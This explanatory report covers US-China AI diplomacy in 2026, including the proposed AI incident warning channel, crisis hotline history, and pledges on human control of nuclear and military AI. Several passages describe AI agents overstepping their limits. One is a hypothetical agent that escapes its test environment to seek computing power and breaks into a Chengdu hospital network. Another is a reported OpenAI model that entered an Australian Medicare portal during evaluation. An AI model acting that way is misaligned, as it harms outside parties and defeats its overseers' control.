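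Bessent then said the United States expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of the technology. Neither government had included these subjects in September. The subject of human control is close to Xi's language. Exchanging testing methods is more ambitious, because it would take the two countries part of the way from notification towards shared tests. It would also need testers on both sides, and China has no direct equivalent of CAISI.

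Exchanging testing methods also fit awkwardly with Trump's position. He had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. An exchange is compatible with that reluctance as long as nobody has to act on the results. It would amount to more than contact only if it changed how either side tested or released its models.

Bessent said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their interests would not always coincide. China had published nothing comparable about the agenda, so the speech is best read as a list of American goals that Beijing had not publicly rejected.

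### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year. The mood was unusually warm. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. But the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the meeting, and the leaders did not settle that dispute.

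The Chinese readout, published as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's view, not as something the two presidents had agreed. It used the words "the two sides agreed" for an action plan to build a relationship of "strategic stability", but did not say whether the plan would cover AI. The readout does not mention the AI dialogue announced eight weeks earlier.

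American officials described a larger result. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

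### Did the leaders agree on "minimum guardrails"?

Some reports also credited Shenzhen with an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an NBC interview with Trump. It quotes him as saying both leaders had a strong interest in SI and "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". Trump added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

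The claim rests on Trump's description of the conversation, not on a published agreement, and the Chinese readout does not mention guardrails. BigGo Finance is also a weak source for his exact words. Its article converts sums of money into yen, which suggests that at least some of its material came through a Japanese report. The White House did publicise a different interview from the same trip, with Fox News, in *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026).

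Even if the quotation is exact, it expresses only a belief that guardrails are a good idea, not an agreement to adopt any. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it. The remark does mark a change of tone from "exactly where it is" in September, and officials on both sides could use it to justify further talks, but it gave them nothing specific to carry out. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) likewise found no new agreement on advanced technology in Trump and Xi's three-way meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin.

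### The missing November session

The SI Dialogue probably did not hold the session both governments had promised. The talks were still "due" on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and officials had not said who would staff the incident channel. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session since then or named anyone who attended one.

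The Board of Trade, which the two countries set up after the May summit to identify goods for lower tariffs, held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced the meeting on 19 November and said that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. The governments were therefore willing to publicise technical meetings that month, but the six-day delay shows that a low-key AI session could have taken place without immediate publicity.

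The governments may instead regard Shenzhen itself as the promised exchange. Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, and Trump says he and Xi discussed AI there. But the agenda for that hour also included tariffs, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan, so they could hardly have covered how each country tests its models before release. If Shenzhen was the November exchange, the dialogue has so far consisted of AI discussions added to meetings about other subjects.

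### What is left for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade is likely to come first. The two governments have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, said that whether it would continue still seemed to depend on the Miami meeting.

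George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. Farm sales would also help Trump in agricultural states after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and the changed politics in Washington as tests of a fragile détente.

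A modest but real result on AI in Miami would be a date for the dialogue and named officials at each end of the incident channel. The two presidents would probably have to agree on these in their own meeting, because the United States, which is hosting the G20 summit, has asked the group not to try to govern AI.

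## How would a warning channel for AI incidents work?

The two governments have published very little about the incident channel. Bessent proposed it on 20 September 2026 for incidents that affect national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he presented it as a line of communication, not a treaty, and Greer said that chip export controls were not on the table. Beijing did not say whether it accepted the proposal until the two governments announced the channel at the end of that week.

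The announcement seems to have settled that a channel should exist and left how it would work for later. In an interview Axios published on 3 October, Bessent said he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Axios may have recorded the interview earlier, but his words suggest that the details were still open. By 10 November, Bessent was describing a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

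The only public indication of how fast a warning must come is the word "swiftly." In mid-November, EconoTimes found nothing public on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The arrangement has no enforcement or verification, so Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

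### Which incidents would count?

Bessent first spoke of incidents that affect national security and now speaks of "serious" ones. An official on duty could not tell from either phrase whether to send a message.

One of the more detailed public designs is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Karson and Koh wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, after the Beijing summit of May 2026. The proposed channel would cover only sudden events in which a malfunctioning, compromised, misused or unpredictable AI system threatens life or property and calls for a large, urgent response. It would exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. It would also exclude attacks that one state clearly launched against the other, which the two governments would handle elsewhere.

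A near miss from the spring of 2026 shows how hard it is to define which incidents should trigger a warning. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026), citing CNN, reports that the US military began preparing to intercept the ship by force. Few AI failures could matter more to Beijing, but because the military did not go through with the interception, the event might fall outside the IAPS definition. A warning would also have required Washington to admit how close it came to intercepting the ship.

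Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster, China Central Television, called in a post for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) took this up and proposed starting with a narrow definition of an incident that the two sides could widen later. A narrow definition would make each message more likely to be taken seriously, but it would also give officials more room to decide that an embarrassing incident does not qualify.

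The idea that each government reports on its own models is also unclear for open-weight models. If criminals in a third country used Kimi K3 on rented servers to attack an American bank, Beijing might not think it had to report the attack, or even know about it.

### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a long programming task. The agent looks for more computing power, gets out of its test environment and breaks into a hospital's network in Chengdu. Doctors there cannot open patient records for several hours. Nobody at the company intended this, and nobody in the US government knows about it.

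A warning from the United States to China would take six steps. An American company notices the incident and tells its government. American officials decide whether it is serious and send a message. Chinese officials decide whether to believe the message, and then both governments respond.

An AI company may take a long time to notice an incident involving its agent. Its logs probably record what the agent did, but someone has to read them, and the agent may have appeared to be working on its assigned task. With an open-weight model, the developer may not be watching, because users run the model on their own machines. The other country may be the first to see a problem. Bessent told Axios about a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and said it had helped convince Beijing of how powerful the technology was.

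### The Medicare breach

A 2026 case shows how long these early steps can take. On 18 June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

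The damage seems to have been small. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened individual patients' records. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems may also have been affected. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the late disclosure.

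The Australian government was responsible for some of the delay. It made the breach public about two weeks after OpenAI reported it, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worries within the government.

The Australian case was easier than the Chengdu one would be. Australia is a close American ally and had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered an attack on its health statistics. OpenAI could approach the agency directly. An American company with no business in China may not know whom to call at a Chinese hospital, and its lawyers might advise against admitting a computer crime to the Chinese authorities. Even in the Australian case, 84 days passed before OpenAI told the government, so a rival government could easily wait longer for a warning.

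### Reporting deadlines

Two American states have set deadlines for AI companies to report serious incidents. China's closest equivalent is a set of rules on cybersecurity incidents above a certain severity, which are not specific to AI.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
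| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Operators of critical infrastructure networks | 1 hour |
| The same Chinese rules | Most other network operators | 4 hours |

The American deadlines apply to the company whose model caused the incident, while the Chinese ones apply to whoever runs the damaged network. A Chinese developer whose agent broke into an American hospital would therefore have no obvious duty under these rules to tell Beijing. Karson and Koh point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but the plan is for officials and sets no deadline for companies.

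In the Chengdu case, the hospital would have to report within hours, while the American company might have 15 days, or one day if it realised that patients were in danger. Beijing could therefore learn of the break-in and trace it to American servers long before Washington heard anything. If Washington then sent a warning a week later, it would look like an excuse.

The two state laws were not written to inform foreign governments, and they have other gaps as a source of warnings. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified on that ground. Companies in California report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to.

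The victim's government will often know about an incident first, so the most useful opening message in the Chengdu case might be a question from Beijing about whether the agent was American. Neither government has said whether the channel would carry questions as well as warnings.

### From Washington to Beijing

Once the company has told someone in Washington about the incident, officials have to decide whether to warn Beijing. Responsibility for frontier AI is split among many American agencies, as Asia Society notes, and they would not all agree. CAISI's model testers might want to send a warning at once, while an intelligence agency might prefer to say nothing because the agent has opened a way into a Chinese network. Unless the agencies agree on a rule in advance, they could still be arguing after the incident is over.

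The existing lines between the two governments would not help much in sending the message. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Karson and Koh instead propose a new civilian line connecting the State Department and CAISI with China's foreign ministry and internet regulator. Technical staff could then explain an incident to people who understood it, without first going through political superiors. The proposal also calls for regular exchanges in quiet periods, so that the staff know each other and the procedure works.

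Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would have the warning line connect the two militaries. He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to judge what was happening. No company reporting rule works that fast, so in such a case the warning would have to come from the armed forces.

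The two proposals suit different incidents. Civilian staff could handle the Chengdu hospital case, where a warning within hours would still be useful, and they are less likely to stop answering because of a dispute over Taiwan. They would be little help in an exchange between military networks. The two governments may need both lines. The one Bessent has described, for incidents involving either country's models, looks closer to the civilian version.

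### Would Beijing believe the message?

The United States would say that a company's AI agent had entered the hospital's computer systems by accident and that the government was not involved, but a government that had ordered the break-in would say the same.

The message would be more useful if it included details such as the time of entry, the accounts the agent used, the files it opened and the steps needed to remove it. The hospital's technicians could check these against their own logs. A match would confirm what the agent had done and show that the Americans were being open about it, although it could not prove that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Sharing these details would also put the sender at a disadvantage, because they reveal how the agent works and which software flaws it exploited.

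Timing also affects whether Beijing would believe a warning. Jiang suggests that a government could report an operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option matters most in the first hours, when American officials would not yet know the cause. An incomplete warning would be risky because they might have to correct it later, but if they waited for a full explanation, Beijing would probably have reached its own by then.

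If Chinese officials believed the warning, the response would be fairly simple. The company would shut down the agent and keep its logs, the hospital would disconnect the affected machines, and both governments would hold back from retaliation while they investigated. Neither government has promised to do any of this. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, Christopher LaRoche says the two countries lack both shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Even a duty to acknowledge a message would improve on what is public so far.

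Godek and Elmgren propose in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that officials from both countries review each incident afterwards. Their model is the maritime safety talks that the two militaries have held under a 1998 agreement. The reviews would let the two sides correct mistakes in the first warning and, over time, learn how reliable each other's messages are. The Center for American Progress suggested beginning before any new emergency, with an American technical briefing on how OpenAI's agent got into Hugging Face, followed by Chinese questions.

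### What the Moscow lines did well

Berkowitz notes that people have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The first Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, carried typed messages rather than voice calls, which gave leaders time to read, translate and think. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour to check that the line still worked.

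One early use of the hotline between Washington and Moscow was close to what an AI incident channel is for. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that the two governments went on to use the line dozens of times. In 1983 the American defence secretary called it "invaluable in major crises".

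The nuclear risk reduction centres are probably a better model for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open one in each capital, staffed around the clock. The centres mostly exchange routine notices, such as those about missile tests and arms control inspections, and leaders do not need to approve each one. A State Department official runs the American centre, with a senior military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh suggest a similar arrangement for AI, with a deputy from CAISI.

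In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too. The best-known message under that arrangement came in October 2016, when the Obama administration accused Russia of interfering in the American election and warned it against doing so. Russia continued to deny interfering. A channel designed to prevent misunderstandings is much less useful when one side believes the other acted on purpose.

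### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China have several crisis lines. They agreed on a secure telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link in 2008, and they opened a cybercrime hotline in 2016. The cybercrime hotline is the closest in subject to an AI incident channel, but there is little public record of either government using it.

Beijing has a poor record of answering calls in crises. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. Karson and Koh say a call on the presidential line went unanswered. Freeman and McFarland describe a separate call, from the American ambassador, which the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to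 answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The Chinese ministry said Washington had not created the "proper atmosphere".

The defence link did work in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used it to reassure them. Freeman and McFarland think the difference from 2023 lies in how each side saw the danger. China wanted to talk when it feared an imminent American attack, and it did not see the balloon as that kind of crisis. By that reasoning, Beijing would read a warning about an AI agent loose in its hospitals, because the damage would be in China.

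### Why China is reluctant

Chinese scholars and foreign specialists give several reasons for the silence. One is that hotlines may encourage the behaviour China objects to. American ship and aircraft crews patrolling near China may take greater risks if they know that a telephone call will calm things down. The title of Freeman and McFarland's article comes from the idea that a hotline is like a seat belt for a speeding driver.

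A government can also ignore a hotline call deliberately. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* quotes Wang Xue of Nanjing University as saying that China refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve". Other Chinese scholars doubt that hotlines can resolve the deeper conflict between the two countries. Hu Bo of Peking University thinks the difference in military power makes China less able than the Soviet Union was to be open with the United States.

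The way the Chinese government works is another obstacle. Officials below the top have little authority to speak to foreigners without approval, and those who do may face suspicion of foreign influence. Reaching a common position can take days. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual based largely on simulations and talks with Chinese participants, adds that lower-level officials avoid or delay reporting bad news to their superiors for fear of punishment.

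These reasons do not all carry over to AI. The seat-belt argument is weaker because American patrols near China are deliberate, while a break-in by an escaped agent is not. Beijing might still have a similar fear, that Washington would use the channel to pass off deliberate hacking as an accident. The bureaucratic obstacles apply in full, because a duty officer who received a warning at three in the morning could not reply, whatever its subject.

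### Is a little-used line worth having?

Pacific Forum (2022) argued that another US–China hotline would give "false hope" of settling disputes faster in a crisis. In an AI incident, American officials might rely on the channel, get no reply and take the silence as a sign of guilt or hostility. Kimmel also thinks a hotline call could fail to connect in a politically sensitive AI incident, as the 2023 call did.

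The Center for American Progress concedes that the two countries have a mixed record with crisis lines, but thinks one could still be critical given how fast AI is developing. A channel would also be inexpensive. The Quincy Institute advises American officials not to treat the lack of an early Chinese reply as hostile. China Brief goes further and reads silence as a sign that Chinese leaders see no immediate threat of escalation. That assumption would be unsafe in an AI incident, because the people who need to decide may not have heard about it yet.

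A warning also differs from a negotiation because it can be useful without an answer. If the Americans send the technical details and someone in Beijing forwards them to Chengdu, the hospital can remove the agent even if no Chinese official replies. Freeman and McFarland describe a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-based line that would let the receiver confirm a message's arrival without issuing a formal reply. A junior officer could send that confirmation without speaking for the government.

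Getting China to send warnings would be harder. An official who learns that a local company's AI agent has got into an American power network would have to report the failure upwards before anyone could tell Washington, and would have good reason to wait. Requiring Chinese developers to report such incidents within hours might change that, though a text line would not. American developers would need a similar federal deadline for the US government to send its own warnings in time.

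## What have the two sides promised on nuclear and military AI?

The leaders of both countries have tried to set limits on military AI, where a failure could do the most harm. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, Peru, in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. Two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Beijing does not appear to have confirmed that. Neither understanding is legally binding, and the two governments have announced no talks on how to apply either.

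### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It also says they thought their countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The Chinese readout, which appears beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, has nearly the same sentence on nuclear weapons but omits the one on military AI, along with American phrases about addressing AI risks and improving AI safety. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a fuller account given by a ministry spokesperson on 17 November, includes all the missing points, so the two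 governments had agreed on the whole passage.

Jake Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the two countries had never made such a statement before. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called it "a big victory" for Biden. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* was less enthusiastic, describing it as the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

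### How Beijing came to agree

The United States had already made this promise on its own in 2022, when the Biden administration said in its nuclear policy review that a human would stay "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make similar statements. China did not respond with a pledge. GZERO Media describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks, which Beijing had suspended that July.

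In September 2024, China also declined to endorse a document containing a nuclear pledge at a summit on military AI in Seoul. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had changed since then, he would not speak for the Chinese and said only that the two sides now had this agreement, which they had not had at Woodside a year earlier (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Scholars in unofficial dialogues had also done some of the groundwork for the agreement.

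The wording may explain part of the change. The Seoul document called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, which would cover the systems that detect an attack, advise leaders and carry out their orders. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, so China could accept it without answering questions about its secret warning and command systems. Xi may also have preferred to make the promise directly to an American president rather than sign a text that two American allies, the Netherlands and South Korea, had sponsored.

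### What the launch decision leaves out

A nuclear launch takes several steps. Satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, and computers and analysts judge whether a signal is real. Advisers then give the leader a list of possible responses. The leader decides, and the armed forces check the order and carry it out. The Lima statement requires human control of the decision but doesn't specify how much of the other steps AI may do.

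Early warning is the most worrying omission. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. If an AI system combined data from hundreds of sensors and reported an attack with 98 percent confidence, an officer with a few minutes to decide might have no independent way to check that figure. If the alarm were false, the US president or Xi would still make the final decision, as the Lima statement requires, but would base it on the system's error.

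AI can also shape the decision through advice. A system that drafts the options may not include waiting, or may rank it last because its designers trained it on war games that rewarded speed. AI-written intelligence reports raise the same problem. An analyst's AI-written report nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship, even though, as far as is known, people made every decision.

The sentence on nuclear weapons does not cover conventional weapons, although they could also start a nuclear crisis. If an autonomous underwater drone attacked a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, the submarine's government might think its rival was trying to disarm it. Only the general sentence about prudence applies to that drone, and almost any military would describe its own programmes as prudent.

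### A promise without a treaty

The Lima statement is a political understanding. Biden and Xi did not sign a common text, and neither government submitted anything to a legislature for approval. The wording is also weak, because the leaders "affirmed the need" for human control without saying what their own countries would do. The statement has no definitions, no procedure for complaints and no way to check compliance.

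The agreement also came two months before Biden left office. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out, he answered, "No, obviously not." At the time, Renshaw and Hunnicutt wrote in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that it was unclear whether further talks would follow.

The Trump administration appears to have neither publicly reaffirmed nor publicly disowned the Lima statement. The American commitment now depends mainly on domestic policy. In December 2024 Congress declared in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This statement of policy does not depend on what China does, though a later Congress can change it. The Chinese commitment depends on Xi, who made the promise himself and is still in office.

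### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding would go further than Lima because it covers conventional weapons as well. It is also much less certain. The main source is an interview that Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the meeting. As AsiaOne quotes him, he described the agreement in more than one way:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
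- SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should be launched without human involvement.

These promises differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover even one drone's choice of target. "Major military actions" would leave many smaller attacks to AI. The last version covers only the start of an operation, so AI could run much of a battle once a human had ordered it to begin.

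Bessent did not define "major". A nuclear strike or an invasion would surely count, but it is less clear whether sinking one patrol boat or shutting down a city's power supply with a cyberattack would. If an autonomous Chinese drone shot down an American surveillance aircraft near Taiwan, the attack might be minor by Bessent's standard but still provoke a major response. One practical reason to include "major" is that warships already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because people would react too slowly, and neither navy is likely to give those up.

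"Involved" could mean even more things. Suppose an officer sends 200 armed drones against an enemy fleet. A human would be involved whether she had to approve each attack, only watched a screen with the power to call the drones back, or ordered the launch and learned an hour later what they had hit. Even requiring her to approve each attack might achieve little if the drones found dozens of targets a minute, since she would have no time to examine them and would probably approve whatever the software proposed.

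Existing policies in both countries also leave room for autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and no rule requires a person to approve every attack. China told a UN meeting in 2022 that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once launched, operate without any human intervention and be able to expand its own abilities beyond what people expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon. Both governments could therefore accept Bessent's formula without cancelling anything they are likely to build.

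### Did China agree?

The Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention weapons or the armed forces. Xi's remark about keeping AI "under human control" applies to AI in general. In Xinhua's text, it comes between a paragraph on drugs, illegal immigration and online fraud and one on Taiwan.

After the Lima meeting in 2024, the Chinese government itself published the nuclear sentence and then added what its first readout had left out. By contrast, no Chinese official appears to have confirmed Bessent's version after Shenzhen.

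The most likely explanation seems to be that Bessent turned a general remark by Xi into something firmer, since the two versions share the idea of human control and differ mainly in the military part. Xi may also have agreed, and Beijing may prefer not to publish anything that seems to limit its armed forces. But an unpublished promise is easy to deny, and Chinese officers would have no reason to follow it if nobody had told them about it. Bessent is also an odd messenger, because he runs the Treasury, which has no authority over American weapons.

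### Votes and signatures

The two countries' behaviour in larger forums is also evidence of how much they are willing to promise. The main international meetings on military AI are the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, REAIM summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
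| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons, November 2023 | For | Abstained |
| Blueprint for action, REAIM summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| Pathways to action, REAIM summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

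The Political Declaration was the Biden administration's attempt to set the rules itself, and more than 50 countries joined it. They agree, for example, to test military AI systems, train their users and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first draft, from February 2023, also had a nuclear pledge as broad as the later one in Seoul, but the final version, from November 2023, dropped it. China has not joined, which fits its general objection to frameworks that Washington defines alone.

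American policy then changed with the president. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the A Coruña document was the first from these summits that neither power supported. The modest text asked countries to affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first, and 40 had signed by late February.

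Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have given a full public explanation for staying out. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each government sees the case for limits but fears that its rivals will not accept them. The American refusal also fits the Trump administration's opposition to global governance of AI, but this cannot explain China's refusal, since Beijing says it wants the UN to lead.

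### The UN vote on nuclear command

The closest UN text to the Lima statement is the resolution on nuclear command, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States among the nine opponents, along with Russia, North Korea, Britain, France and Israel. China is not on that list, so it must have abstained, because RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either abstained or voted against.

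The resolution goes much further than what the United States and China agreed in Lima, so this is not necessarily a retreat by either country. In Lima they agreed only on human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution demands that people keep "control and oversight" over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including the parts that use AI. That system includes the sensors, computers and radio links around the decision. The resolution also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and the nuclear powers often oppose texts that press them to disarm.

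RSIS explains the nuclear states' general attitude more simply, saying they do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. By abstaining, China avoided siding with Washington and Moscow against most of the world, but it did not accept the demand either.

The US shift is clearer in its votes on a broader UN resolution on military AI and international security. The United States supported the first version in 2024. In November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing the next one, which still passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China does not appear to have voted against it.

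Most countries want to go further on autonomous weapons than the United States or China does. Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* reports that 164 countries backed a 2023 UN resolution calling for urgent action. A second resolution a year later won 161 votes and set up talks in New York open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war make a new treaty unnecessary. China says it supports a treaty, but it defines autonomous weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover very little.

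These votes do not directly affect what the two militaries do. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the nuclear resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. RSIS thinks the resolution has at least given governments a place to keep discussing how much control people have over these systems. The United States and China could take part in that discussion without having voted for the text.

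### What the two militaries talk about

The leaders' promises will affect real weapons only if military officers discuss them. The two militaries meet, but political disputes often interrupt their talks. Defence ministers Lloyd Austin and Dong Jun spoke in April 2024, as both sides were reopening contacts (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). In Lima, Biden and Xi welcomed the renewed military channels and said they should continue. Within days, Dong declined to meet Austin at a regional conference, the first such breakdown in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

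Military contacts improved in 2026. In May, Pete Hegseth became the first American defence secretary to accompany a president to China, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*. He and Dong talked at the state banquet but do not seem to have met separately. Before the September summit, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing better communication channels. The leaders then told their militaries to speed up work on a crisis-communication memorandum.

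The working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The Pentagon sent Cynthia Carras, its principal director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side. According to the American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed "additional channels" for managing crises and ways to communicate quickly. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), stresses carrying out the presidents' agreements and avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation". The two accounts are compatible, and neither mentions AI.

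Officers from both sides also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for their regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. They reviewed how well each side had followed the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The published summary does not mention AI or drones, even though Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the second day.

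The officers may have discussed AI without saying so, since the summaries are only a few sentences long. But there is no public sign that they have taken up either of the leaders' promises. The maritime talks would be a natural place to start doing so, because uncrewed ships and aircraft are becoming more common. A captain who meets a Chinese drone at close range would want to know whether a person is steering it and whether anyone will answer the radio.

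### Are such promises worth anything?

Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, so sceptics can point out that the Lima statement did not require either country to give up a weapon or a plan. Neither side can check whether the other is keeping the promise, because the relevant software is inside each country's most secret networks. Even an inspector who saw a person order a launch could not tell how freely that person had decided.

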